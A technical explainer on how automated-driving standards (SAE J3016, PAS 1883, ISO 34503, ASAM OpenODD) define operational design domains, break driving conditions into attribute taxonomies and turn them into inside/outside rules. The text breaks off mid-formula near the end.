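# Attribute taxonomies for the operational design domain in automated-driving standards

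## What an operational design domain is and which documents describe it

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Developers build nearly all such systems for limited conditions, such as motorways in dry weather or one district of a city by day. The conditions a developer designs a system for are its operational design domain (ODD). Buyers, regulators, insurers and local authorities can learn from a written ODD where and when to expect the system to work. Developers also start from the ODD when they choose tests and assemble a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), defining the ODD is the first step in establishing what an ADS can do.

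### The definition

Other documents repeat the definition of operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. The first edition of J3016, published in 2014, used "driving mode" where the current edition uses ODD. SAE International dropped the older term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that make up an ODD.

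The current wording defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions are described as "including, but not limited to" restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics.

An ODD in this sense belongs to a system or one of its features, not to a car. In SAE International's vocabulary, a feature is what a system does at one level of automation within one ODD. The same car may have adaptive cruise control, a highway assistant, a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams and automated valet parking, largely on shared hardware, and each has its own ODD. A feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when all of those variables meet their criteria. For example,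 a traffic-jam feature for freeways in fair weather is outside its ODD in a snowstorm, even if the road is right and the traffic is dense enough. Applying test results for that feature to the parking feature requires further argument, even if the two share sensors.

An ODD is a statement of intent, as the word "designed" indicates. SAE International explicitly treats levels of automation this way. Manufacturers assign a level rather than measure it, and no complete set of tests could verify it. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. Similarly, in its guide to describing ODDs, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) argues that the manufacturer has to describe a vehicle's ODD because a third party cannot determine all of it by testing. The limits of an ODD also need not match the limits of what the system can do. For example,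 a system that could drive at night may have an ODD that ends at dusk. Manufacturers may also set these limits for commercial reasons, and SAE mentions revenue potential and risk management.

ISO 34503 uses stronger wording than SAE in places. Its introduction describes an ODD as the set of conditions in which an ADS can drive safely, while clause 5 returns to the conditions in which the developer designed it to operate safely. The difference matters because a manufacturer can truthfully state which conditions it designed the system for and still be wrong that the system drives safely in them. Keeping SAE's sense is cleaner, with the ODD as the range of conditions over which the developer claims safety and the safety case as the source of reasons to believe that claim.

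SAE's list of conditions is open-ended, and its example ODDs combine different kinds of conditions. One vehicle's ODD is a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A truck's ODD is a sea port and the particular roads from there to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime. The definition does not require the military-base ODD to mention rain, and a reader cannot tell from the omission whether the vehicle may drive in it. Shakeri (2024) adds in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that SAE leaves the terms "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. This objection is fair, and later documents address part of it by listing the conditions an ODD can mention.

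### Levels of automation and the edge of the domain

What happens when a vehicle reaches the limits of its ODD depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels according to how the person and the system share the dynamic driving task. This task is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include deciding whether, when and where to travel. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver performs part or all of the task. At Levels 3 to 5, an ADS performs all of it while engaged.

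A Level 3 system relies on a person who need not watch the road but must be ready to take over. When the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then either drives on or stops the vehicle. At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. If nobody takes over, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, perhaps on the hard shoulder.

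A higher level of driving automation does not mean a wider ODD. Level 4 shuttles have carried people around airports for decades, on a fixed course behind physical barriers and sheltered from the weather. SAE regards a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather as a much harder technical problem.

Level 5 is the only level of automated driving without a limited ODD. ISO describes its ODD as unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. SAE International describes a Level 5 system more carefully, as one that can drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive an ordinary car within its region of the world. A flooded road or a white-out snowstorm may therefore still stop it, and a system that stays inside the United States for legal or business reasons can still count as Level 5. ISO 34503 applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, where developers have ODD limits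 to specify.

### The documents and their standing

J3016 gives developers little guidance on writing an ODD. SAE International explains that, because ODDs vary so widely, the document has less detail on their attributes than on the division of work between system and user. An attribute is a named feature of the operating conditions, such as rainfall or road type. J3016 is also intended to be descriptive and imposes no requirements. SAE warns against calling a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it doesn't fit the definition of a level.

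In 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a hierarchy of attributes as PAS 1883, a fast-track specification sponsored by the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, repeated SAE's definition and added a tree of attributes with three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. AVSC had published its lexicon four months before PAS 1883, and Shakeri cites a preliminary set of attributes in six categories from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. PAS 1883 went beyond a shared vocabulary by setting requirements for a minimum hierarchy, but its scope expressly excluded the format in which a developer should write the ODD.

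ISO 34503 contains both a taxonomy, informed by BSI's hierarchy, and requirements for a definition format. These include rules for including, excluding and attaching conditions to attributes, and for defining boundaries that different readers will interpret the same way. An ODD in this format must be readable by people. For a machine-readable format, ISO referred to a project then in progress at the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, which ASAM (2025) completed as OpenODD 1.0.0. OpenODD is a data model in UML, a standard notation for the structure of software and data, and specifies how taxonomies relate to the rules built on them. A developer can store an ODD as a YAML text file, as a spreadsheet or in ASAM's scenario description language, and can convert it between these formats.

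PAS 1883 lost its original purpose when ISO 34503 incorporated the hierarchy, and the requirements are now in the ISO standard. BSI withdrew the 2020 text and reused the number for a new edition. According to BSI (2025), the new PAS 1883 is guidance for users of ISO 34503, with more on grammar, additional examples and none of the superseded material. A citation of PAS 1883 in a paper from the early 2020s probably refers to the withdrawn edition.

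| Document | Published | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| J3016, SAE International | January 2014, latest revision April 2021 | Current |
| PAS 1883:2020, BSI | 31 August 2020 | Withdrawn 25 March 2025 |
| ISO 34503, ISO | August 2023 | Current, first edition, no revision listed |
| OpenODD 1.0.0, ASAM | 3 April 2025 | Current |
| PAS 1883:2025, BSI | 2025 | Guidance on ISO 34503 |

Of these, J3016 looks the most likely to change soon. ISO/SAE PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent to it. ISO/SAE moved that document to the formal stage "to be revised" in June 2023 and began work on a successor, ISO/SAE TS 22736, that August. As of July 2026, the 2021 text was still the published edition, so the ODD definition above remains in force, though its wording may be revised.

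### Four domains: a shuttle and a city

ISO 34503 uses three related terms beside the ODD. Suppose a developer designs a shuttle for city streets with speed limits up to 30 km/h, in daylight, with no more than light rain. Those conditions are its ODD. A city wants to run a shuttle between its railway station and its hospital from six in the morning until midnight, all year round. The conditions on that route during those hours, including dark winter evenings, some snow and a stretch of 50 km/h road, are the target operational domain (TOD). The conditions around one shuttle at a given moment, such as moderate rain, fading light and a cyclist alongside as it crosses a bridge, are its current operational domain (COD). Operational domain (OD) is the general term for any set of operating conditions, whether real, like those of all the city's streets, or synthetic, like those in a simulator.

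The ODD is a specification of one system, whereas the TOD describes a place and stays the same whichever supplier's shuttle the city buys. ISO does not apply this distinction consistently. A later clause gives the example of a city council developing an "ODD definition" as part of a procurement specification. The council knows about its streets and timetable, which make up a TOD. Its tender document is best read as the minimum ODD that bidders have to offer.

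Shakeri finds a similar mistake in the phrase "ODD taxonomy". A hierarchy such as ISO's lists conditions that vehicles in general may meet, while an ODD changes whenever a system's sensors or design change, so the hierarchy classifies the OD. Shakeri uses "OD" more broadly than ISO does, to mean all the surroundings in which vehicles move, and defines an ODD as the subset for which engineers designed a particular system. Shakeri also separates the ODD, which can contain infinitely many combinations of values, from the ODD specification, the finite set of statements that defines it. This second distinction matters because developers exchange and compare only specifications, and two that look quite different may define the same ODD.

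### When the place is larger than the design, and when it is smaller

Whether the shuttle can serve the route depends on how its ODD and the city's TOD overlap. Clause 5 of ISO 34503 describes this relationship in two different ways. Its opening paragraph states that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, which means that the place has all the conditions the developer designed for and others besides. Later, the clause states that the ODD of any ADS operating within a TOD can generally be expected to be a superset of that TOD. Both can be true of the same shuttle and city only if the two sets are identical.

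The most likely explanation is that one sentence describes what developers tend to find and the other what a customer should demand. ISO next describes the TOD as a requirement for the ODD of every system meant to operate there. It ends the clause by allowing either domain to include the other, depending on the design and the requirements.

If the ODD contains the whole TOD, the city can run its full timetable, because no street, hour or kind of weather on the route takes the shuttle outside the conditions it was designed for. Any design work for conditions that never occur in the city is wasted unless the vehicle later moves to a harsher route. This conclusion depends on a complete description of the TOD, however. If the council forgot the week in which a street market closes the road to the hospital, the ODD covers the TOD as described but not the conditions the shuttle meets that week.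 ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that occurs in a TOD, so the shuttle needs a way to stop safely even when the ODD appears to contain the whole TOD.

If the TOD extends beyond the ODD, the part outside the ODD needs a plan. For the shuttle, that part is the dark hours, the heavier rain, the snow and the 50 km/h stretch. ISO calls for risk mitigation here, with an objective boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The city could reduce the gap by running the service only in daylight and along another street. The developer could widen the ODD, which requires new design work and new evidence. Otherwise the city and the developer accept the gap and manage it in operation. A Level 4 shuttle then pulls over when the rain becomes heavy and its passengers wait, while a Level 3 shuttle hands over to a person, who must be available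 throughout the service. Khastgir also mentions milder measures, such as a lower maximum speed in rain or a degraded operating mode.

Strictly, the shuttle fits neither of ISO's cases. Its ODD includes quiet streets in other towns that are not on this city's route, so the TOD does not contain the ODD, and the dark hours ensure that the ODD does not contain the TOD. Partial overlap of this kind is probably common, and clause 5 passes over it. For deployment only one of the two differences counts. Writing TOD \ ODD for the conditions that belong to the TOD and not to the ODD, the city can run the service without special measures for leaving the ODD only if

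TOD \ ODD = ∅.

The conditions in ODD \ TOD have no bearing on whether this route is safe to serve.

### Domain and scenario

An ODD describes operating conditions, and a scenario adds the behaviour of actors under those conditions. For example, the shuttle's ODD includes a T-junction where a side street meets a main road, with no traffic lights, a 30 km/h limit, dry weather, and cars and cyclists on both streets. In one scenario at this junction, the shuttle is waiting in the side street to turn onto the main road. A car approaches at 40 km/h, and a cyclist pulls up on the shuttle's inside just as a gap opens behind the car. The shuttle should stay where it is until the cyclist has gone.

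ISO describes a scenario in the same way, but in general terms. The scenario combines an instantiation of the ODD, meaning one particular selection from the conditions the ODD allows, with the desired behaviour of the automated vehicle and the behaviour of other traffic participants, including the events that trigger that behaviour. Road users appear in both the ODD and the scenario, which can be confusing. The possible presence of cyclists is a condition in the ODD, while a particular cyclist drawing up on the inside at a particular moment is part of the scenario.

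Any number of scenarios can occur within one part of an ODD. The cyclist at the junction, for example, might arrive a second later, wobble or turn off. The same behaviour can also occur in different conditions. ISO gives the example of a blind-spot detection test, which testers could run on a motorway or a city-centre road. The ODD still limits which scenarios are relevant. ASAM contrasts a shuttle on predefined urban routes, among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway chauffeur for dry, four-lane divided roads. The shuttle would routinely encounter the cyclist at the junction, but that scenario is outside the motorway chauffeur's ODD.

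ISO wants testers to sort scenarios by whether they fall inside the ODD, outside it or at its boundary. Scenarios outside the ODD show whether the system refuses to operate where it should not. ISO also requires the whole set of test scenarios to be compared with the ODD definition, to analyse how much of the test space the set covers. This comparison concerns operating conditions, so a developer who has tested the shuttle at a T-junction in every permitted kind of weather may still have tried only one thing a cyclist can do there.

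## How the standards divide driving conditions into attributes

A developer who wants to allow a shuttle to drive in light rain on city streets needs agreed names for kinds of rain and kinds of street. PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 each organize these names into a tree, with the same three main branches. Khastgir puts things that cannot move under scenery, things that can move under dynamic elements, and mainly the weather and the state of the air under environmental conditions. Each branch divides into narrower attributes, and those that are not divided further, such as "T-junction" or "volcanic ash", are called leaves.

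The table shows the taxonomy as BSI published it in 2020. Developers may extend it where it describes their operating environment poorly, but should avoid additions that conflict with it.

| Branch | Attribute | What it divides into |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones | Geo-fenced areas, traffic management zones, school zones, regions or states, interference zones |
| | Drivable area: type | Motorways (with or without active traffic management), radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking, shared space |
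| | Drivable area: geometry | Straight or curved; divided or undivided, pavements, edge barriers, types of lane together; up-slope, down-slope or level |
| | Drivable area: lanes | Dimensions, markings, type, number, direction of travel |
| | Drivable area: signs | Information, regulatory or warning; variable or uniform; full-time or temporary |
| | Drivable area: edge | Line markers, paved or gravel shoulder, grass shoulder, solid barriers, temporary line markers, none |
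| | Drivable area: surface | Type, features (damage), induced conditions |
| | Junctions | Roundabouts (normal, compact, double, large, mini; with or without signals); intersections (T-junction, staggered, Y-junction, crossroads, grade-separated) |
| | Special structures | Automatic access control, bridges, pedestrian crossings, rail crossings, tunnels, toll plazas |
| | Fixed road structures | Buildings, street lights, street furniture, vegetation |
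| | Temporary road structures | Construction detours, refuse collection, road works, road signage |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| | Particulates | Marine particles, mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash |
| | Illumination | Day (elevation and position of the sun), night or low ambient light, cloudiness, artificial light |
| | Connectivity | Communication with vehicles or infrastructure, by cellular network, satellite or WiFi; positioning by Galileo, GLONASS or GPS |
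| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Density of agents, volume, flow rate, agent type, special vehicles |
| | Subject vehicle | Speed; optionally, fixed routes and permitted manoeuvres |

### Following a branch to its leaves

The scenery branch includes "drivable area", a term broad enough to cover the footpaths and shared spaces where some low-speed shuttles run instead of roads. Under it is drivable area surface, which has three parts. The surface type is loose (gravel, earth or sand), segmented (concrete slabs, granite setts or cobblestones) or uniform (asphalt). Surface features are cracks, potholes, ruts and swells caused by traffic and weather. Induced conditions include ice, snow, a wet road and contamination such as leaves, oil or mud. Khastgir lists standing water separately from a flooded road. Standing water tends to collect in dips, whereas a road floods when water arrives faster than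 the drains can carry it away.

The path through the dynamic elements is shorter, running from traffic to agent type, where the required entries are vulnerable road users and animals. Vulnerable road users are people more easily injured than the occupants of a car, lorry or bus, such as cyclists, horse riders and people on mobility scooters. The attributes of traffic also include density, volume and flow rate, but Khastgir gives no unit or scale for any of them, so a developer who limits a shuttle to "medium traffic density" has to define the phrase.

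The environmental branch, by contrast, lists rainfall under weather and specifies it as a number with a unit and conditions on how to measure it.

### Rules for measuring rain, wind, snow and light

Khastgir requires developers to give rainfall intensity in millimetres per hour. Names for different intensities are optional, and developers may choose a different scale from the one he suggests:

| Name | Rainfall rate |
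|---|---|
| Light rain | under 2.5 mm/h |
| Moderate rain | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Heavy rain | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Violent rain | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Cloudburst | over 100 mm/h |

Along with a rainfall rate, the developer must state the time interval and area over which it is averaged, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Suppose 5 mm of rain falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. A gauge that reports once an hour gives 5 mm/h, which is moderate rain. A gauge that reports every minute gives about 60 mm/h during the shower, which is violent rain. Similarly, a weather radar gives one average for each square of its grid, so if rain falls at 40 mm/h on a tenth of a square and nowhere else, the radar shows 4 mm/h. An ODD with a limit of 10 mm/h would therefore include both showers if the developer used the hourly and grid-square averages, even though the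 rain exceeds the limit when measured over shorter intervals or smaller areas.

Even at a well-specified rate, rain can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones, which affect a vehicle's sensors differently. Khastgir therefore suggests that developers may also name the type of rain. Frontal rain comes with large weather systems, convective rain is showery and can be very intense, and orographic rain occurs over hills. The type gives an indication of drop size, how patchy the rain will be and how quickly it will begin.

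Developers need to specify wind in metres per second as both an average, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust, defined as the peak of a 3-second rolling mean. They may use the Beaufort scale, which has 13 steps from calm (up to 0.2 m/s) to hurricane force (32.7 m/s and above). Strictly, its speeds apply 10 metres above open, flat ground, so a shuttle between tall buildings may meet quite different wind from what the nearest weather station reports.

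An example in PAS 1883's annex omits most of this information. It describes an off-road trial by the Capri project at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and allows rainfall up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s. The rainfall limit has no measurement interval or area. The wind limit could be an average or a gust, and if it is an average, the vehicle will at times meet wind above 15 m/s while still inside its ODD. The annex is informative, so the example breaks no requirement, but it suggests how easily a developer can set a limit that two readers will apply differently.

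For snowfall, the bands are compulsory and are defined by visibility, with no snowfall rate. Snow is light if visibility is greater than 1 km, moderate if it is between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy if it is less than 0.5 km. Khastgir explains that snowfall rates are difficult to measure and that the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. Visibility is a workable substitute, but it has two weaknesses. The grade applies only where snow alone is clearly limiting the view, so it can't classify a mixture of snow and fog. It is also based on human sight. In his notes on fog and dust, Khastgir points out that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. A radar may perform quite differently in two snowfalls of the same grade.

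For mist and fog, he proposes the meteorological optical range, which can be measured without an observer. It is the distance in metres over which the light in a parallel beam from a standard lamp falls to 5% of its original strength. It suits cameras better than radar, for the same reason.

For light, day means more than 2,000 lux, night means less than 1 lux, and "low ambient light" covers everything between. A dark winter afternoon may therefore count as low ambient light well before sunset. A lit street at midnight may too, because street lamps often give several lux. By day, the developer also states the sun's elevation in degrees and whether the sun is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side.

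### Categories, bands and quantities

The leaves differ in what a developer can do with them.

| Kind of leaf | Examples in PAS 1883 | How a developer limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | T-junction, cobblestones, bus lane, GPS | Name the permitted ones |
| Ordered band | Snowfall, cloudiness, the optional rain and wind scales | Name the highest or lowest permitted band |
| Count | Number of lanes | Give a minimum or maximum |
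| Continuous quantity | Rainfall rate, wind speed, lane width, curve radius, elevation of the sun, vehicle speed | Give a range and a unit |

Some categories are mutually exclusive, such as left-hand and right-hand traffic, but a road can be wet, covered in leaves and full of potholes at once. A form that allows only one answer per attribute would therefore work for direction of travel but not for surface conditions.

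Bands are easier to read than quantities, but they lose detail, and their boundaries must be set carefully to avoid overlap. In Khastgir's scale, rain at exactly 7.6 mm/h is both moderate and heavy. The suggested scale for cloud uses oktas, or eighths of the sky, and counts one okta of cloud as both "clear" and "partly cloudy". Bands also don't always match a system's limits. The Capri vehicle's limit of 10 mm/h is inside the heavy band, so no choice of named bands could express it.

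A measured quantity with a unit that gives an attribute its value is a parameter. Lane width in metres is one, and so is the radius of a curve. Mistakes in parameters can be hard to notice. One example ODD in PAS 1883 allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m. Read literally, that is a curve with a radius below 2 millimetres. The developer in the example almost certainly means the curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius R:

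κ < 1/500 m⁻¹, or R > 500 m.

Most engineers would correct this without a second thought. A program that compared the limit with a map would reject every road.

### Conditions that could go in more than one branch

The standards divide driving conditions into things that cannot move, things that can, and the surrounding air, but it is not obvious where a wet road belongs. Placement matters most when a developer sets one rule for a whole branch, because the rule then applies to everything in it. For example, a developer who allows all scenery, the branch for things that cannot move, also allows icy roads.

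Rain is an environmental condition, but the wet road it leaves is scenery. The two need separate entries because each can occur without the other. A road can stay wet for hours under a clear sky, and whether it floods depends on the drains as well as the rain. The classification depends on where the water is, regardless of how it got there. Likewise, falling snow is an environmental condition and lying snow is scenery. Limiting a shuttle to light rain therefore does not rule out flooded streets.

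Mirage fits this principle badly. Khastgir lists it with the surface conditions because the apparent reflection from the road can affect sensors, but the cause is hot air above the road.

ISO adds a note to its definition of scenery that a non-movable element need not be static, and gives traffic lights and movable bridges as examples. "Non-movable" must therefore mean something like "fixed in its place", since a bridge that opens for ships does move. In its introduction to OpenSCENARIO, its standard for describing scenarios, ASAM instead classes the road layout and road furniture as static, and whatever changes as dynamic, including weather, lighting and the states of traffic lights. This division suits simulators because they can load a fixed road network once and then update everything else. A team that uses both standards has to remember that "dynamic" has a different meaning in each.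 The two definitions can coexist because ISO limits its definition of scenery to the context of an ODD.

Khastgir divides every kind of roundabout into those with signals and those without, but does not divide intersections this way. A developer who wants to limit a shuttle to T-junctions without traffic lights therefore has to express the condition through the entry for signs or add an attribute.

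A parked car counts as traffic because it can move, and a shuttle passing it has to allow for a driver pulling out. A bollard is street furniture, which belongs to scenery. Refuse collection is harder to classify. Khastgir lists it with road works among the temporary road structures, although it consists of a lorry that stops and starts and a crew who walk in the road. Under the definitions, the lorry and crew are dynamic elements, and only the obstruction they cause resembles a structure.

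The vehicle's own speed is also an ODD attribute, under "subject vehicle". Unlike rain, speed is under the system's control, so a shuttle can bring itself back within a speed limit by slowing down. Speed still belongs in the ODD because a system may cope with heavy rain at 20 km/h but not at 50. The attribute needs a precise name, since a road's speed limit belongs to scenery and the speed of other vehicles belongs to traffic. In ASAM's worked comparison between a city and a vehicle, the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h and the vehicle drives no faster than 50. The two are compatible if the vehicle can cope with other traffic at 60, but they would appear to conflict if both attributes were labelled only "speed".

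Khastgir also allows developers to list manoeuvres, such as turning right or changing lanes, as attributes of the subject vehicle. This is useful for a degraded mode in which a vehicle with a fault may keep driving but not change lanes. It also means that the ODD partly describes the vehicle's abilities as well as its surroundings. ISO puts internal aspects of the vehicle in an informative annex under a different name, "operational design conditions".

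Connectivity falls under environmental conditions, which Khastgir defines as "weather and other atmospheric conditions". That definition does not cover a mobile-phone network, but ISO's explicitly includes information technology connectivity. ISO's definition also includes other conditions of the environment that are not scenery, so anything that does not fit elsewhere can go in this branch. Khastgir requires connectivity attributes only where the system needs a connection to drive safely.

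Loss of a positioning signal can fall under connectivity, through the strength of the GPS signal, or under scenery, as an "interference zone" among tall buildings or dense foliage. The overlap is useful to a planner, who can mark a zone on a map but cannot map the signal strength at a future time. It also means that two developers can exclude the same street for the same reason under different branches of the taxonomy, and a comparison by attribute name will miss the match. Street lighting also has two entries, with the lamps under fixed road structures and their light under illumination.

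### Changes from PAS 1883 to ISO 34503

ISO kept most of the hierarchy. The drivable area still divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface, and junctions still divide into roundabouts and intersections. "Fixed road structures" became "basic road structures", and "temporary road structures" became "temporary drivable area structures". Under dynamic elements, "traffic" became "traffic agents", which ISO defines as anyone who uses a road, including the pavement and other adjacent spaces.

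The clearest addition in the ISO standard is ambient air temperature, which has its own clause ahead of wind, rainfall and snowfall. PAS 1883 mentions temperature only in a note at the end of the entry on illumination. The note lists further attributes a developer may take into account, including humidity, air pressure, hail, freezing rain and solar flares. The ISO committee seems to have been unsure where temperature belonged. The 2022 draft listed "outside air temperature" as an environmental condition separate from weather, but the published standard includes it under weather.

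ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, written before ISO 34503 was finished, uses temperature to show how a developer might extend PAS 1883. The example adds an attribute called "too cold", with a threshold of 20 °C in one notation and −20 °C, presumably the intended value, in the other.

The definition of a vulnerable road user also changed. Khastgir compares a person's risk of injury with that of somebody inside a vehicle. ISO refers to non-protected road users and adds people with disabilities or reduced mobility and orientation to the examples. This wording makes it clearer that a developer should consider how people perceive and respond to a vehicle, as well as how easily it could hurt them. For example, a pedestrian who cannot see a shuttle may step out in front of it.

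ISO also had to adapt a British list for other countries. Khastgir's radial and distributor roads are Britain's A-roads and B-roads, and his motorways include "smart motorways". The ISO standard has an annex of example ODDs for various regions, and the 2022 draft listed Canada and the United States.

All the measured values above come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, which BSI (2025) has replaced. Developers who need current requirements should use the ISO standard.

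### Other ways to divide the same conditions

AVSC's lexicon includes many of the same attributes. ASAM's OpenODD concept paper combines it with PAS 1883 in a set of sample trees and marks the source of each entry. The AVSC entries often divide weather more finely. They include hail, sleet and freezing rain, and they list fog and mist separately, whereas Khastgir has one entry for both. AVSC also contributed two connectivity attributes, fleet management and obstruction.

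The rain bands ASAM takes from AVSC agree with Khastgir's up to 7.6 mm/h. Above that rate, AVSC classes all rain as heavy. An ODD that allows "heavy rain" therefore stops at 50 mm/h under Khastgir's scale but has no upper limit under AVSC's, so it would include a cloudburst. A buyer comparing two vehicles by band name could easily miss this difference.

German researchers often use layers instead of branches. The PEGASUS project, which developed test methods for automated driving on motorways, described scenarios in six layers: the road; infrastructure such as signs and barriers; temporary changes to both, such as road works; movable objects; environmental conditions; and digital information. PAS 1883 instead puts road works under scenery and connectivity under the environment. Because the PEGASUS layers describe scenarios, they also include the manoeuvres of other vehicles.

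### Separate trees for attributes and parameters

The hard cases above concern which branch a condition belongs to. ASAM's more basic criticism of existing taxonomies is that the link between a parent and its child means different things at different points, and that nobody has formally specified it. PAS 1883 contains many examples. A T-junction is a type of intersection, lane width is a measurement of a lane, and cloudiness is listed under illumination because cloud affects the light.

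People can usually work out what each link means, but ASAM planned OpenODD mainly for computers, and a program needs one rule for moving down the tree. If the rule is that every child is a type of its parent, a ban on intersections correctly extends to T-junctions. But the same rule turns permission for lanes into permission for "lane width", which means nothing without a number.

As a remedy, ASAM proposes building two trees. In each, every child must be a type of its parent, as a sports car is a type of car, and siblings should ideally not overlap. One tree contains attributes such as rain, each of which is either part of the ODD or not. The other contains parameters such as rainfall rate and drop size, each with a data type, a unit and possibly a range. Links connect each parameter to the attribute it describes. For rain, the attribute tree shows whether the ODD includes it, and the parameter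 tree gives the limit of 2.5 mm/h.

This is an improvement for quantities. It makes missing units easier to find, and ASAM requires a unit for everything except pure ratios. It also lets one attribute have several parameters. Another ASAM example, for instance, defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm.

Moving the numbers elsewhere does less to fix the categories. ASAM's sample tree lists "obstruction" as a type of connectivity, although an obstruction is something that blocks a connection. It also lists drizzle as a particulate, while Khastgir's entry under particulates covers only droplets that do not fall as precipitation. Sibling categories are also hard to keep from overlapping, because a road surface can be both wet and muddy. ASAM calls the trees a sample and does not claim they are complete, so these faults lie more in the example than in the idea. They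 still show that difficult decisions about names remain after the numbers are moved.

The concept paper left open how to link the two trees. Options included stating the links in the taxonomy or creating them through functions or classes in a programming language. ASAM does not mention separate trees for attributes and parameters in its summary of the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0. The standard does clearly keep the taxonomy separate from the rules built on it. It also supports translation between human languages, which should help with terms like "A-road".

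Other formats separate names from numbers more simply. ASCS's *ODD*, a reference page for the ODD tags in ASAM's labelling standard OpenLABEL, has two entries for the elevation of the sun, a yes-or-no tag and a decimal number in degrees. This is the same split that ASAM's two trees make, but applied attribute by attribute.

Data types can also distinguish attributes. In *VeriODD*, Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) present a tool that translates ODDs from YAML text into logical formulas that a computer can check. They derived their taxonomy from a car manufacturer's internal material and refined it towards OpenODD's YAML format, but leave full alignment with the latest version to future work. In their example ODD for a parking assistant, the length of a parking lot, the presence of a curve and the state of the surface are all entries of the same form. The tool declares the length as a whole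 number, the curve as true or false, and the surface as text.

The types separate numbers from names, but they leave out information that a parameter needs. The developer writes that the parking lot must be longer than 12 m. In the formula this becomes "greater than 12", and the description of the current situation gives a length of 13 with no unit. A length of 13 feet, about 4 metres, would therefore pass the check. The length is also stored as a whole number, so it cannot be 12.5 m. The surface can hold only one text value, and the example has separate values for a puddle and for snow cover, so it cannot describe a parking lot that has both.

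## How attributes become a rule for what is inside and outside

An ODD specification has to classify every combination of attribute values that a vehicle could meet, such as light rain on a cobbled street at dusk, as inside or outside the ODD. A combination is inside if the developer designed the system to drive in those conditions. The specification therefore defines a function from combinations of values to "true" (inside) or "false" (outside).

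### The membership function

Shakeri's formal model supplies the parts. Each attribute A₁, …, Aₙ has a data type D₁, …, Dₙ, which is the set of values it can take. An assignment x gives every attribute one value. The membership function is

f : D₁ × … × Dₙ → {true, false},

and the ODD is the set of all x for which f(x) = true. The vehicle's current operational domain (COD) is also an assignment. To check whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, a program evaluates f for those values. ASAM compares this to a database query that selects, out of all possible situations, the ones that satisfy the ODD's conditions.

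Shakeri gives the example of a system for motorways, without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. The example uses three attributes (road type, presence of a pedestrian, speed), with one statement about each, and f is true only when all three statements are true. On an empty motorway at 50 km/h, the system is inside its ODD, and one pedestrian takes it outside. At exactly 60 km/h, the system is inside according to the verbal description, which allows speeds "up to" 60, but outside according to the formula, which requires a speed below 60. The difference is too small to affect safety, but a tester who wants to test the boundary has to know which version is right.

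Some attributes have no value in some places. The Capri shuttle, an example in PAS 1883's annex, ran in a shared space without lanes, and its checklist lists lane type, lane markings and signs as "not applicable". A function that returns true or false needs a rule for this case too. Without such a rule, a reader has to guess whether the shuttle may enter a space with a marked cycle lane.

### Limits and conditions

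Developers build f from a few simple devices.

| Device | In words | As a condition on the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Allow motorways and A-roads | road ∈ {motorway, A-road} |
| Exclusion | No up-slopes | slope ≠ up |
| Numeric limit | Rain below 2.5 mm/h | r < 2.5 mm/h |
| Condition | Motorways only without rain | road = motorway ⇒ r = 0 |
| Inheritance | No junctions | no T-junction, no crossroads, no mini-roundabout, and so on |

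The arrow means "if … then". A condition of this form is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the fourth row rules out motorways in rain and does not affect other roads. If every line of an ODD is a restriction like these, f is true where all of them hold.

A numeric limit needs a comparison as well as a number and a unit. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) used Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, to write an ODD template based on ISO 34503. The template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m, so a program would reject a typing error such as 28. However, the exported example gives the lane width as 2.8, with no unit or comparison, which could mean at least, at most or exactly 2.8 m. It is probably a minimum, since ASAM notes that fixing an attribute to a single value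 rarely makes sense in an ODD.

Conditions can also change a numeric limit. Khastgir's example is a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD has a similar vehicle that may drive at up to 80 km/h, or 40 km/h in heavy fog, and gives the rule in two proposed notations. One of them amounts to

v ≤ 80 km/h and (heavy fog ⇒ v ≤ 40 km/h),

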